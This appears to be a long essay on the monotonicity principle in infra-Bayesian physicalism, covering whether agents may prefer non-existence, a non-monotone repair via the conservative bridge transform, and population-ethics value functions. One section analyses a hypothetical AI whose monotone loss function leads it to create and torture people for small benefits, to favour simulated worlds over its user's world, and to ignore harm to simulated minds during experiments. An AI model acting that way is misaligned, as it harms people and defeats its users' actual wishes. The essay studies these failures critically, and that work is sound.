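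Someone might prefer their own death to living on because they expect a good afterlife, which living on would delay. But the empty universe contains nobody who could have an afterlife, and the participants will never live there. To object to adding a miserable person for a similar reason, they would have to believe, for example, that souls wait in a happier place until they are born, so that creating the person takes someone out of it. A few participants may have believed this, but the large majority who objected are unlikely to have.

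## The view that monotone preferences should be accepted

Kosoy and Appel's last suggestion, which they considered the least plausible, is that the principle is right and people should change their preferences to match it. Surveys can't refute this view directly, because its supporters can grant that most people object to added suffering and reply that those people are mistaken. But supporters need an argument strong enough to outweigh the judgement that an empty universe is better than one whose only inhabitant is in agony.

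### Where advanced minds might end up

In a review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* written about a year after its publication, Kosoy had no comfortable answer to the clash with human preferences but still called the theory the best guess about "the type of mind to which all sufficiently advanced minds eventually converge". Kosoy didn't offer this as a reason to adopt monotone preferences, but one can build an argument from it:

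1. Sufficiently advanced minds all become physicalist agents of the kind the theory describes.
2. Such agents have monotone preferences.
3. If every mind that thinks well enough ends up with preferences of a certain kind, people should adopt them too.

The third step has some appeal because people accept similar corrections elsewhere. Many people who are told about a woman who campaigned for social justice as a student think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. They usually change their minds once somebody points out that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Preferring an empty universe to an unhappy one might be a similar mistake that is harder to see.

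The evidence for the first step is indirect. Kosoy and Appel wanted to stop agents from treating their own observations as special, as in the example of the towel over the camera. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* lists several other problems their theory solves, such as how an agent can care about things it never observes and what it means for two agents to have the same values. An arbitrary fix for one problem would be unlikely to solve the others. The essay therefore takes the theory's success as evidence of a "deeper truth" about agents, and suggests more speculatively that AI systems may come to behave like physicalist agents.

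But these advantages come from valuing computations instead of observations, and the 2025 version keeps that feature while dropping monotonicity. One item on the list depends on dropping it. An AI that predicts what a person would do by simulating them in full detail may create a simulated person who suffers (mindcrime). According to the essay, a physicalist agent would avoid such a simulation if running it could mean a significant loss, and would use rougher methods. A monotone agent never counts an extra computation as a loss, so it lacks this reason to avoid the simulation. If solving many problems at once is evidence about where minds converge, it favours physicalist agents without monotone preferences, and the second step fails.

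The third step is also doubtful. Someone who gets the bank teller problem wrong can be talked into a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The typical person from the earlier example can't be exploited this way merely because they assign a loss of 0.5 to there being nothing and 0.9 to there being only pain. An agent with ordinary probabilities can act on those preferences without contradiction.

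Kosoy gave Filan a more direct reason for giving up such preferences: "it's not meaningful to try to prefer for a program not to run". An agent that always plans for the case in which the program runs can do nothing to satisfy the preference. Since the preference can never guide a choice, it seems the agent could drop it without losing anything. For anyone who already reasons like Kosoy and Appel's agents, this may be the best argument for accepting the principle.

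For most people, though, the wish does guide choices. Someone who thinks hidden suffering is very unlikely will refuse to switch on the earlier machine, which has a 99% chance of starting P, although a monotone agent may switch it on. To conclude that the wish makes no difference to choices, this person would have to accept both worst-case reasoning and the liberal bridge transform. That combination conflicts with their preferences, which is a reason to doubt it.

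One commenter on Kosoy's review was less troubled by the principle because it fitted some thoughts they had while reading *Anthropic Bias*, Nick Bostrom's 2002 book about how to reason from the fact that one exists. In one of Bostrom's examples, Adam and Eve know that if they have a child, they will have billions of descendants, and they resolve to have one unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. Under a form of reasoning that Bostrom examines, they should expect the deer, because if billions of people were going to exist, being one of the first two would be an extraordinary coincidence. The commenter saw such cases as trades, in which people give up a large amount of existence for a strange influence over events, and wondered whether "amount of existence" is the basic currency of reality.

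This is weak support for the principle, and the commenter claimed only to have moved a little towards the theory. The reasoning about the deer depends on how many descendants there would be and works just as well if all of them would be miserable, so it gives no reason to think their existence would be good. Kosoy and Appel's agents also don't count identical copies, so for them an "amount of existence" could only mean the variety of things that exist.

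### Preferring death as a side effect of evolution

The same commenter proposed the evolutionary account mentioned earlier, in which the wish to die is a side effect of a strong aversion to injuries that ruin an animal's chance of reproducing. The commenter imagines that this aversion works through "subagents", parts of the mind obsessed with escaping certain kinds of suffering. Another possibility is that a part of the mind that simply wants not to exist evolved because it was useful.

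If either story is right, the wish not to exist resembles a phobia. Someone terrified of flying may miss a sister's wedding, and on reflection they would rather be rid of the fear. The commenter suspects that a preference for non-existence would also disappear under enough reflection. The commenter argues that evolution would never have produced agents that preferred to die if it had had unlimited computing power for building brains.

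That last claim is doubtful even as biology. A worker honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal, and natural selection favours this because workers pass on their genes mainly through the queen's offspring. An animal may also spread its genes better by dying if it can no longer reproduce and eats food its relatives need. Evolution with unlimited computing power would produce animals that wanted to survive only when survival helped their genes.

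Even if the evolutionary account explains where the preference came from, it doesn't show that the preference is a mistake. The fear of flying is irrational because the person overestimates the danger, and better information should weaken it, but a patient in agony isn't overestimating anything. Evolution also explains why people want to live and why parents love their children, and few people think this explanation is a reason to give these up. Since evolution produced both the wish to live and the wish to escape agony, the commenter needs a reason for trusting the first more than the second.

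The account also covers only a person's own death. An animal's fear of injury doesn't obviously explain why people would rather a stranger in an otherwise empty universe had never existed. Compassion may have evolved because it helped relatives and allies, and people may now extend it to imaginary strangers. But then the objection would come from caring about others, which is harder to dismiss as a malfunction.

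### Whether everything that exists is good

Neither argument gives a reason to think that a life of agony is no worse than no life at all, but an older doctrine might. Augustine and Aquinas held that evil is a privation, the absence of a good that something ought to have. Blindness is an evil in a person but not in a stone, because people are meant to see. On this view, everything that exists is good to the extent that it exists, so a thing with no good left in it would not exist at all.

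Kosoy and Appel derived their principle from the mathematics of the bridge transform, and it has no historical link to this doctrine. The comparison is only between the principle's claim that added existence is never bad and the doctrine's claim that existence is always good.

Augustine wanted to explain how a good God could have created a world with evil in it. He answered that God created only good things, and that evil is not a thing anyone had to create. In the *Enchiridion*, he points out that a wound stops existing when a doctor cures it, rather than moving somewhere else, because it was only a lack of health. In *On Free Choice of the Will*, he ranks a horse that strays above a stone that can't stray, since the stone stays put only because it has no sensation or movement of its own.

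Suppose somebody applies this to the universe with one tortured inhabitant. The inhabitant is alive, perceives things and can think, all of which are good. Everything wrong with their life is something missing from it. Creating this person therefore added some good to the universe and no evil thing, so it seems that the universe can't be worse than when it was empty.

The standard objection to treating pain as only a lack is that pain is plainly something present. A person with a broken leg has a feeling they badly want to be rid of, whereas a numb leg has no feeling. If pain were only a lack, it would be hard to explain this difference, or why a painkiller helps someone without healing the injury.

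Defenders of the doctrine have three main replies. One is that the evil is the injury, and the pain only makes the person aware of it. This doesn't fit cases where pain continues long after an injury has healed, or where a painkiller leaves the patient better off.

A bolder reply is that pain itself is good. People born without the ability to feel it often injure themselves badly because nothing warns them to stop. Augustine thought a painful wound better than painless decay, and Aquinas argued that someone who has been harmed is better off feeling it than failing to notice or mind. But in the same discussion Aquinas says that sorrow and pain are evil in themselves. In any case, a warning is useful only to someone who can act on it, and the tortured inhabitant of the empty universe can't.

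The most promising reply is that the lack is in the person's mind. Severe pain takes away peace and the ability to think about anything else, which are goods that people ought to have. But a permanent coma takes away more of these goods than permanent agony does. If the badness of a condition is only the good missing from it, the coma should be worse, yet most people would surely choose it over the agony.

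Even if one of these replies works, the doctrine doesn't imply monotonicity without a further assumption about how to compare worlds. Suppose a person ought to have ten units of good and has only three. If we add up the good that is present, creating this person improved the universe by 3. But if we count privations against a world, the universe now has a shortfall of 7, whereas the empty universe had none because nobody there was deprived of anything. Both methods are compatible with the view that evil is a privation, but only the first guarantees that adding a life never makes things worse.

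Aquinas didn't think the doctrine settled what people should prefer, since he allowed that the damned could reasonably wish to escape their misery by not existing. The doctrine does show that monotone preferences are less foreign to philosophy than they first appear. But the goodness of existence implies them only on the disputed assumption that the good in being alive always matters at least as much as the suffering.

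### An AI with a monotone version of its user's values

A more modest defence is that an AI with monotone preferences would usually do what its user wanted, even if the user's preferences stayed non-monotone. Kosoy and Appel considered this in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, but their default conclusion was that the theory would need to become more general before anyone could use it to align an AI with human values.

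In their toy case, the user's values concern the history of a world like Conway's Game of Life. The AI somehow learns the user's loss function and then minimises a monotone version of it, built with the same best-stretch formula used for the agent that wants gliders to exist. The numbers below are invented, and the worst possible world has a loss of 1.

| Outcome | User's loss | AI's loss |
|---|---|---|
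| One good world | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One bad world | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Destruction of everything | 0.5 | 1 |
| A good world and a separate bad one | 0.6 | 0.1 |

An AI with monotone preferences agrees with its user whenever there is a single world that runs its full course, including about suffering inside that world. Such an AI would refuse to have a man tortured so that a child could have an ice cream if both lived in the same world, because the torture would replace that world's history with one the user likes less, rather than add something to the original history.

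They disagree about the last two rows. The AI will choose a bad world over destruction, and it won't object to a bad world that exists alongside a good one. Kosoy and Appel thought neither difference was likely to matter much, because if the only options left are destruction and something worse, then "something has gone terribly wrong at a previous point", and an AI that has already made a good world usually has no incentive to make a separate bad one. They concluded that the result would be close to the best one for the user in all probable scenarios, but warned that they could easily have overlooked a way it could fail.

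The first kind of disagreement can affect choices long before anything has gone wrong. Suppose two plans each have a 99% chance of producing a good world. The first has a 1% chance of destroying everything, and the second has a 1% chance of producing a permanently bad world. The user prefers the first plan and the AI prefers the second. An AI that plans for rare disasters will face many such choices.

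A reader of Matolcsi's essay on the monotonicity principle observed that hellish conditions rarely arise by chance and that somebody usually has to create them, as people do in wars. This supports Kosoy and Appel's view that worlds worse than nothing are improbable, but it also means that such worlds are most likely when the AI has a powerful enemy. One advantage of monotone preferences is that they give the AI no reason to give in when the enemy threatens to create a separate world of torture, and an enemy who knows this has less reason to make the threat. However, the AI also has no reason to stop an enemy who creates that world anyway.

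Kosoy and Appel mention that an AI with several users might have an incentive to give each of them a separate world instead of finding a compromise. Suppose Alice and Bob would each have a loss of 0.3 in a shared world and 0.1 in a separate world designed for each of them. The AI considers separate worlds an improvement for both. But if Alice's world contains things that Bob regards as atrocities, Bob's real loss might be 0.8. The AI's calculation leaves this out because it counts only the world that is best for Bob.

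Simulations could create another incentive. Kosoy told Filan that a physicalist agent values a simulation of something as much as the thing itself. Suppose the AI can't reduce the loss of the user's own world below 0.3 but can run a detailed simulation of a world with a loss of 0.1. Running the simulation lowers the AI's loss to 0.1, and as long as it keeps running, the AI has no reason to care what happens to the user's world. One could try to write a loss function that ignores simulations, and Kosoy and Appel briefly suggest something similar for copies of an agent. Without such a restriction, the second kind of disagreement could affect everyone the AI was supposed to help.

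### When suffering comes with a benefit

The AI in the toy case judges each world as a whole. The principle also permits a monotone AI that adds up the values of separate lives. If the user's loss falls with every happy life and rises with every wretched one, an AI using the monotone version of that loss counts the happy lives in full and ignores the wretched ones, because it assumes that the wretched lives are already being lived somewhere.

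A monotone AI wouldn't necessarily create many wretched lives, because each one would use energy and computing power that could support a happy life instead. Matolcsi reports that Kosoy has sometimes considered this argument, which is more specific than the remark about incentives in the 2021 paper. Matolcsi strongly opposes relying on this defence.

Opportunity cost protects people when suffering competes with something good for the same resources, but this protection can fail when getting something good requires the suffering. In the ice cream deal, the AI compares the benefit with the resources that the suffering uses up and leaves out the suffering itself.

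Suppose a happy life lowers the loss by 1 for both the user and the AI. A wretched life raises the user's loss by 50 and uses resources that could have supported one happy life. The AI can obtain some benefit, such as a small improvement to a medicine, only by creating a new person and experimenting on them painfully until they die. If the benefit is worth g, creating this person changes the AI's loss by 1 − g and the user's by 51 − g.

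| Value of the benefit (g) | Change in the AI's loss | Change in the user's loss | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.5 | +50.5 | Refuses, as the user would |
| 2 | −1 | +49 | Accepts, against the user's wishes |
| 60 | −59 | −9 | Accepts, as the user would |

The AI makes the wrong choice whenever the benefit is worth more than 1 and less than 51. Opportunity cost sets only the lower limit of this range. If the wretched life needed a thousandth of the resources of a happy one, the AI would accept the deal for any benefit worth more than 0.001. The errors also accumulate: after a million deals like the one in the middle row, each involving a person with a different history, the AI has lowered its own loss by a million and raised the user's by 49 million.

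Farming provides a familiar example of suffering that comes with a small benefit. Farmers keep hens in cramped cages because it makes eggs slightly cheaper to produce, not because they want the hens to suffer. Someone who thinks a caged hen's life is worse than no life would want the farmer to give up the saving, but a farmer who gave the hens' suffering no weight would have no reason to do so.

Opportunity cost also disappears when there is nothing better to do with the resources. Kosoy and Appel's agents gain nothing from a second identical copy of a happy life, so an AI with a very large universe to fill would eventually need new kinds of lives. A reader of Matolcsi's essay imagined an agent that creates the most satisfying lives first and then less satisfying ones, possibly stopping at some neutral level. A monotone agent has no level below which another life counts as a loss, so it may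 be indifferent to creating wretched lives or may want to create them too. Matolcsi replied that an agent probably wouldn't create people whose lives were very bad overall if it gave suffering a large enough negative value, but a monotone agent can't give suffering a negative value.

The AI's error would be harmless only if every plan that involves wretched lives had an available rival with no wretched lives and more good in total. The AI would then avoid the suffering because it preferred the rival plan. Such a rival will often exist, because people in agony rarely achieve much and the AI would usually gain by making them happy.

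But "often" isn't enough, because if the best plan without suffering falls short of another plan by the value of a single happy life, the AI will choose the other plan however many wretched lives it contains. A tiny advantage can therefore lead to unlimited harm, and nobody could rule this out without checking every plan available to the AI.

The user could forbid the AI to create new minds, even when creating them would lower its loss. This would block the deal over the medicine, but also any plan to create happy people. It would be an odd precaution for someone who had sincerely accepted monotone preferences, since they would not object to the deal.

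## The view that the formalism is at fault and can be repaired

If a theory gives an agent no reason to refuse the ice cream deal, the theory may be wrong. Kosoy and Appel ranked this explanation second in 2021, and Kosoy has since found a way to change the theory so that it no longer requires monotone preferences.

The requirement came from combining the liberal bridge transform with worst-case reasoning. Kosoy's repair changes the transform, and a commenter has proposed changing the worst-case reasoning instead.

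### The cheap repair

In 2021, Kosoy and Appel themselves suggested keeping only the maximal points of the bridge transform. For the computer with the broken screen, the liberal transform allows both a larger α, on which the program isn't running, and a smaller one, on which it is. This repair keeps only the larger α. The universe then runs a program only if something in the physical description requires it to, so the agent can conclude that the program behind the blank screen isn't running.

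The problem appears when the agent adds the processor's temperature, which depends on the output, to its description. It then has to conclude that the program is running after all. The simple repair had led it to rule this out based on a correct but incomplete description, whereas the liberal transform would have left the possibility open.

Kosoy and Appel expected this to "spoil ability to learn in some way", without saying how, but the worry is understandable. An agent is smaller than the universe it lives in, so all its hypotheses about that universe leave something out. Kosoy developed infra-Bayesianism largely to let agents learn in this situation. When an agent relies on incomplete descriptions, a description with no mistakes about physics shouldn't lead to mistakes about what physics computes. The simple repair breaks this rule whenever the missing detail matters.

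### What an agent may believe about computations

Kosoy outlined a fuller repair in a short note, and Marcus Ogren published it with proofs in April 2025, in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. (Kosoy now calls the theory Formal Computational Realism.) The first step is to work out which beliefs about running computations make sense, whatever transform they come from.

The answer is what Ogren calls a computationalist hypothesis. It is a set of distributions over pairs (γ, α), where γ is the list of correct outputs and α is the set of lists that the physical facts leave open. The probabilities in a distribution may add up to less than one, which makes it possible to discard some cases and keep the rest. Apart from some technical requirements, the set has to meet two conditions:

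1. The correct list γ always belongs to α.
2. Take any distribution in the set, replace each γ with another according to some fixed rule, and discard every case in which the new γ isn't in α. The result must also be in the set.

The first condition means only that the physical facts can't rule out the truth. The second means that an agent can't be sure of a computation's result unless the universe runs that computation.

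Suppose there are three computational universes, numbered 1 to 3, and the agent thinks that γ could be 1 while α is {1, 2, 3}. Nothing physical distinguishes the three, so the agent must also allow that γ is 2 or 3 with the same α. But if α is {1}, replacing 1 with 2 produces a case that must be discarded, and the agent can be certain that γ is 1. In the earlier multiplication example, this means that nobody can know that 7 × 9 is 63 unless something somewhere has worked it out.

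An agent can still know enough about a painful experience P to want it never to run, even if the universe has never run it. Ogren points out that one can know a lot about a result without knowing it exactly. A man who hates getting wet and isn't attracted to men can predict that he wouldn't enjoy being kissed by a man in a thunderstorm. He would need the full computation only to know precisely how he wouldn't enjoy it.

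The same conditions also connect choices with their consequences. Suppose a guard program outputs 1 or 0, and the universe runs P exactly when the output is 1. Whether P runs then reveals the guard's output, so Ogren's Proposition 4 implies that the universe also runs the guard program. An agent therefore can't believe both that its own decision determines whether somebody suffers and that nothing is running the program that makes that decision. (If the guard has more than two possible outputs, the universe may run it only in part.) Kosoy adds that when two programs are logically equivalent, the universe runs either both or neither.

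Mixing computationalist hypotheses, or keeping only what several of them have in common, always gives another computationalist hypothesis. Ogren treats this as weak evidence that the definition picks out something natural. The two new conditions also avoid a problem with the 2021 version. That version accepted a hypothesis only if the liberal transform would leave it unchanged, which forced the agent to allow for more computations to be running than its hypothesis gave any reason to expect.

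### Building the conservative bridge transform

The agent still needs a way to get from its beliefs about physics and mathematics to a computationalist hypothesis. The conservative bridge transform does this in four steps:

1. Apply the liberal bridge transform.
2. Keep only the maximal elements in the information order. One distribution is higher than another in this order if it has at least as much probability, with some of it possibly moved to a larger α, while γ and the physical state stay the same. Moving up the order means running fewer computations.
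3. Replace γ in every way that α permits, and add the resulting distributions.
4. Add all mixtures of these distributions and their limits (the closed convex hull), then everything obtained by lowering some of the probabilities (the downward closure).

The second step is the easy repair. The third prevents the agent from being certain of an output that nothing computes. For example, if the agent considers γ = 1 possible with α = {1, 2}, this step adds the possibility of γ = 2 with the same α. The fourth turns the result into the kind of set that infra-Bayesian agents use to represent their beliefs.

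The conservative transform always produces a computationalist hypothesis. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* also shows that if we start with such a hypothesis, treat α itself as the physical state and apply the transform, we get the same hypothesis back (Proposition 3). It follows that every computationalist hypothesis, including those on which a particular program isn't running, is the conservative transform of some set of beliefs about physics and mathematics (Corollary 1). The liberal transform can never produce a hypothesis on which a particular program isn't running, because it always allows for the universe to be running every program.

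### The losses for pleasure and pain

Suppose an agent has to choose between two policies. One leads to a universe containing a machine that runs P and displays its output, in which nothing depends on G. The other leads to a universe in which nothing depends on either program. (As before, the example leaves out the agent's own program.)

If the machine displays 0, two of the four computational universes, 00 and 10, are compatible with the display. The conservative transform keeps both in α, so the universe runs only P. In the universe without the machine, all four are compatible with the physical facts, so α contains all four and the universe runs nothing. The agent's losses are now the same as its original losses.

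| Outcome | Typical person's loss | Liberal transform | Conservative transform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| G alone | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| P alone | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Both G and P | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With the conservative transform, the agent is no longer indifferent between the two policies and chooses the empty universe.

It also stops gambling with other people's pain. Take the earlier machine, and suppose the agent gives a probability of 1% to a hypothesis on which the machine will start G and 99% to one on which it will start P. Switching it on has an expected loss of

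0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.893,

against 0.5 for leaving it off. The agent leaves it off unless the chance of G is above 4/7, just as the typical person does.

The conservative transform allows an agent to object to P, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will. In Matolcsi's example of suffering inside quarks, a hypothesis might leave open two physical states for the inside of a quark, one that depends on P's output and one that doesn't, without giving a probability to either. The conservative transform keeps both, and an agent that plans for the worst will assume that P is already running there. Creating P then adds nothing, and the agent is as indifferent to it as before. But this indifference now comes from a particular hypothesis, and the agent can have other hypotheses on which quarks contain no minds.

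### When ruling something out adds a possibility

The conservative transform keeps the same maximal elements as the simple repair, so it has the same difficulty with the broken screen. Ogren gives an even simpler example of the problem, with two computational universes, 1 and 2, and only one possible physical state. This is like having a single program with two possible outputs, in a physical universe that looks the same whichever output the program gives.

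| What the agent believes about the output | α under the liberal transform | α under the conservative transform |
|---|---|---|
| It could be 1 or 2 | {1, 2}, {1} or {2} | {1, 2} |
| It is 1 | {1} | {1} |

An agent that moves from the top row to the bottom row has only ruled something out. Its beliefs about what is running become narrower too under the liberal transform, but under the conservative transform the agent goes from being certain that the program isn't running to being certain that it is.

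If the program is P, the agent's worst-case expected loss rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Ruling out a possibility can't normally raise an infra-Bayesian agent's worst-case expected loss, because the worst of the remaining cases is never worse than the worst of the original ones.

The belief in the bottom row is easier to defend than it looks, because an agent that has learned the output has a memory that depends on it. The universe therefore does run the program, if only inside the agent. Kosoy and Appel made a similar point in 2021 when discussing whether there is an objective fact about which computations the universe runs. They argued that once an agent inside the universe has learned a mathematical fact, the physical state of the universe reflects that fact. On this view, the mistake in the example is to assume a single physical state, because learning the output changes the agent's memory.

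The top row is harder to defend. The agent starts with no information about how physics and mathematics are related. The liberal transform turns this into the belief that any relation is possible, while the conservative transform turns it into what Ogren describes as a confident claim that "there is absolutely no connection between computations and physics". The agent's lack of information is a poor reason for such confidence.

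An agent can partly protect itself by considering several hypotheses. In the broken screen example, it might assign 80% probability to a hypothesis in which nothing depends on the program's output and 20% to one in which the processor's temperature does. Since the agent transforms each hypothesis separately, it will think the program has a 20% chance of running. If it later finds that the temperature varies with the output, it can shift its confidence to the more detailed hypothesis without contradicting its earlier beliefs. This works only if the agent thought of that hypothesis in advance, which an agent much smaller than the universe will often fail to do.

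### Hidden computations and the limits of learning

Kosoy still thinks that the monotonicity principle contains some truth about learning. In the note that introduced the repair, Kosoy wrote that an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that it isn't. A screen that displays the right output is good evidence that something has computed it, but no observation rules out that the program is running somewhere the agent can't look.

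So an agent's beliefs about hidden suffering come mostly from the probabilities it starts with. Let q be the probability it gives to hypotheses on which P is running out of sight whatever the agent does. On those hypotheses, creating P adds nothing, because the theory doesn't count identical copies. On the others, creating P in an otherwise empty universe raises the loss from 0.5 to 0.9. The expected cost of creating P is therefore

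0.4 × (1 − q).

| Probability that P is already running (q) | Expected cost of creating P |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 0 |

The agent will accept any deal whose benefit outweighs this loss. When q is 1, it behaves just like an agent with monotone preferences. So the repair restores the objection to suffering in proportion to the agent's confidence that the suffering isn't already happening somewhere.

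An agent that prefers simple hypotheses should usually have a low q. Adding a hidden torture chamber to a description of the universe takes extra information, and ten extra bits cut the description's probability by a factor of about a thousand. The exception is a universe so large that simple laws produce P somewhere without anyone having to specify it. But those laws would probably produce the child with the ice cream too, so the gain would shrink along with the loss.

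The asymmetry is more serious for anyone who wants a regret bound, which is a guarantee on how much worse an agent does than if it had known from the start which hypothesis was true. Suppose somebody repeatedly offers the agent a benefit worth 0.1 in exchange for creating a new victim, whose suffering would add 0.4 to the loss. On one hypothesis, each victim is already suffering the same thing out of sight, and the agent should accept. On another, none of them is, and the agent should refuse. Both hypotheses predict the same observations, so the agent can't learn which is true. It may lose 0.3 each time it accepts, or give up 0.1 each time it refuses.

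A monotone agent avoids this dilemma by treating the victims as already suffering under both hypotheses, and it always accepts. Its learning problem is easier only because it doesn't care about what it can't learn. The example partly supports Kosoy and Appel's suspicion that dropping monotonicity would make learning harder. It doesn't show that monotone preferences are correct, since an agent can care about a question it can never answer.

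Nobody had proved regret bounds for physicalist agents when *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* came out. Ogren called the missing link to learning theory the biggest remaining gap in the theory, because a proof that an agent is safe would have to rely on such bounds. It was therefore still unclear how serious the repair's drawbacks were.

Kosoy has sketched a definition of learning that avoids part of the difficulty. The agent starts with fixed beliefs about physics and learns only about mathematics, since some experiments on the physical universe would do irreversible harm. During a training phase, one part of the agent runs computational experiments on a simulator and uses the results to write a program that then controls what the agent does in the world. q is part of the agent's fixed beliefs, and the designer has to choose it well.

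The experiments raise the problem of mindcrime again, because an agent that objects to simulated suffering will want to avoid some of the computations it could learn from. In Kosoy's sketch, the agent ignores all side effects of its experiments, including any harm to simulated people, so that it can experiment freely. Ogren also suspects that a fear of mindcrime could interfere with learning, and suggests that the agent might disregard mindcrime on a single trusted computer. Under either proposal, an agent that objects to P everywhere else would be indifferent to P in its own thinking, where it might be most likely to create P.

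### Quantum mechanics

Researchers had also built on the liberal transform before the repair existed. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* applies it to an agent that repeatedly measures a quantum system and records the results on a memory tape. In the standard Copenhagen interpretation, each measurement has a single result, and a formula called the Born rule gives its probability. In the physicalist model, nothing selects a single result, and the universe can run the agent through several histories at once.

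The main theorem concerns the highest probability the agent can give to the universe running it through none of the histories in a certain group. This probability is close to 1 if the Born rule makes those histories very unlikely, and close to 0 if it makes them very likely. The two interpretations therefore roughly agree about which experiences to expect, even though they disagree about how many histories occur.

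Asking how likely a history is to occur would have been more natural. But under the liberal transform, the highest probability that a history occurs is always 1, however improbable it is according to the Born rule, because a more detailed description could always reveal a copy of the agent that has lived through it. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* connects this result directly to the monotonicity principle.

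The model also relies on refinement when it takes larger and larger collections of measurable quantities and keeps only the beliefs compatible with all of them. This is reasonable if extra detail only narrows the agent's beliefs, but with the conservative transform, extra detail can replace them. In the case of the broken screen, the less detailed description implies that the program is certainly not running, and the more detailed one implies that it certainly is, so keeping only what both allow would leave the agent with no usable belief.

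Ogren notes that several of the proofs use the monotonicity principle and suggests redoing the work without it in future research. The result could matter a great deal to an agent that objects to suffering. If people live through many histories at once, some of those histories are presumably terrible, and the agent needs to know which ones its choices can prevent.

### Pessimism that stops at a neutral level

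The commenter on Matolcsi's essay who observed that hellish conditions rarely arise by chance also wanted to change the worst-case reasoning. The commenter accepts that pessimism is usually sensible, because most of the things people care about are carefully ordered, and a random change to a human body or a city nearly always makes it worse.

Some things are worse than random. On a multiple-choice test with five options per question, guessing gets about 20% of the answers right, so a student who deliberately chooses wrong answers would do better by guessing. Meteorites that fall on a minefield will set off some mines and make it safer. Similarly, someone who throws a spanner into a torturer's machinery will probably help the victims, even without knowing how the machinery works. An agent that always expects the worst would predict that the sabotage makes things worse.

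The commenter's alternative, "Meso-Bayesianism", sets the utility of a completely randomised world at zero and has the agent assume that uncertain outcomes will be as close to zero as possible. As a result, good plans turn out less well than the agent hoped, but hells also turn out less bad than their creators intended.

This fits the sabotage example well but works badly when the agent itself might create the hell. Suppose the neutral level is an empty universe, with a loss of 0.5, and a machine, if switched on, will either start P or do nothing. The agent has no idea how likely each outcome is. Under worst-case reasoning, switching the machine on has a loss of 0.9, so the agent leaves it off. A Meso-Bayesian agent assumes the outcome closest to neutral, which is that nothing happens. It is therefore indifferent between switching the machine on and leaving it off, and would switch it on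 for a reward as small as an ice cream.

The Meso-Bayesian rule also doesn't remove the original problem if the agent keeps the liberal bridge transform. Under that transform, each outcome has a range of possible expected losses, because more programs could always be running. Worst-case reasoning uses the highest loss in the range, while the Meso-Bayesian rule uses the one closest to 0.5.

| Outcome | Range of expected losses | Worst case | Closest to neutral |
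|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| G alone | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| P alone | 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Both G and P | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

For P alone, a 20% chance of P alone and an 80% chance of both programs gives exactly 0.5. The numbers are less extreme, but both rules give the same ranking. The agent is still indifferent between an empty universe and one that contains only pain.

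An agent can expect sabotage to help without a special rule. It can have an ordinary hypothesis about how machines break down, learn that random damage usually stops them from working, and apply this to a torturer's machines as well as anyone else's.

The proposal also lacks a definition of the neutral level that a physicalist agent could use. We can sensibly ask what a city would become after enough random damage, but the corresponding question is much less clear for an agent whose loss depends on which computations the universe runs, with no reference to how the universe changes over time.

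The commenter admits not knowing how the change would affect the proofs behind infra-Bayesianism, and at least one important result would fail. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* explains that, in the existing theory, an agent's set of beliefs determines its worst-case expected loss for every loss function, and those losses determine the set. Suppose that one Meso-Bayesian agent is certain that the universe will be empty, while another has no idea whether it will contain nothing, G or P. If an empty universe is the neutral level, both agents expect exactly the neutral loss, whatever their loss function is, so the values they assign would not show which agent was certain.

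## Which value functions can represent a harmful added life

Even when a theory allows an agent to object to suffering, someone must still decide which additions the agent should object to and how strongly. The conservative bridge transform leaves this almost completely open. Since the 1970s, philosophers and economists who study population ethics have compared formulas for this purpose, to rank worlds with different numbers of people. They usually write value functions, in which higher numbers are better and which can be negated to give loss functions.

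Most of the formulas start with one number per person, measuring how good that person's whole life is for them. Which lives count as harmful depends mainly on where zero lies on this scale and on how the formula treats experiences that have already happened elsewhere.

### Where zero lies

Zero is arbitrary on a scale for whole worlds but not on a scale for lives, because adding the same number to the value of every life can change which world is better. Suppose a world has one inhabitant, whose life is worth 10, and we add someone whose life is worth −6. The total falls from 10 to 4. If we add 7 to the value of each life, the two lives are worth 17 and 1, and adding the second person raises the total from 17 to 18, so the same life now counts as a benefit.

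Greaves points out in *Population axiology* that a total is well defined only relative to a zero point. The usual choice is the level at which a life becomes worth living. In *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001) call a life neutral if it is as good as one in which the person has no experiences. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, Arrhenius (2000) instead compares a neutral life with one that has nothing good or bad in it.

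People can accept these definitions and still disagree about particular lives. Arrhenius notes that someone who thinks only pleasure and pain matter would consider a life of a few happy days worth living, while someone who thinks a good life needs other things might not. An agent that sets zero too low will create people whose lives aren't worth living and count each as a gain.

A value function must also assign a value to the empty world. If it adds up the value of lives, the empty world gets 0, so a world is net negative exactly when its lives sum to less than 0. Averaging leaves the empty world's value undefined, so it has to be chosen separately, as with averages over copies.

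### The same additions under seven rules

Let n be the number of people, u₁ to uₙ the values of their lives, and Q the average of those values. The best-known formulas are:

- Total value: V = u₁ + … + uₙ, which equals nQ.
- Critical-level value: V = (u₁ − c) + … + (uₙ − c), which equals n(Q − c), where c is a fixed level, usually positive.
- Average value: V = Q.
- Variable value: V = f(n)Q, where f(n) grows with the population, but by less each time, and never passes some ceiling.

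Thomas Hurka proposed variable value in 1983, and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng later gave it a precise form, f(n) = 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹, where k is between 0 and 1. If k is 0.9, f(2) is 1.9 and f(3) is 2.71.

All four formulas treat two identical lives the same way as two different ones. Other rules give repeated lives less weight. For example, m identical lives worth u each might together count as u or u√m instead of mu. Another rule counts only the best-off life, as Kosoy and Appel's original formula for selfish agents does with copies.

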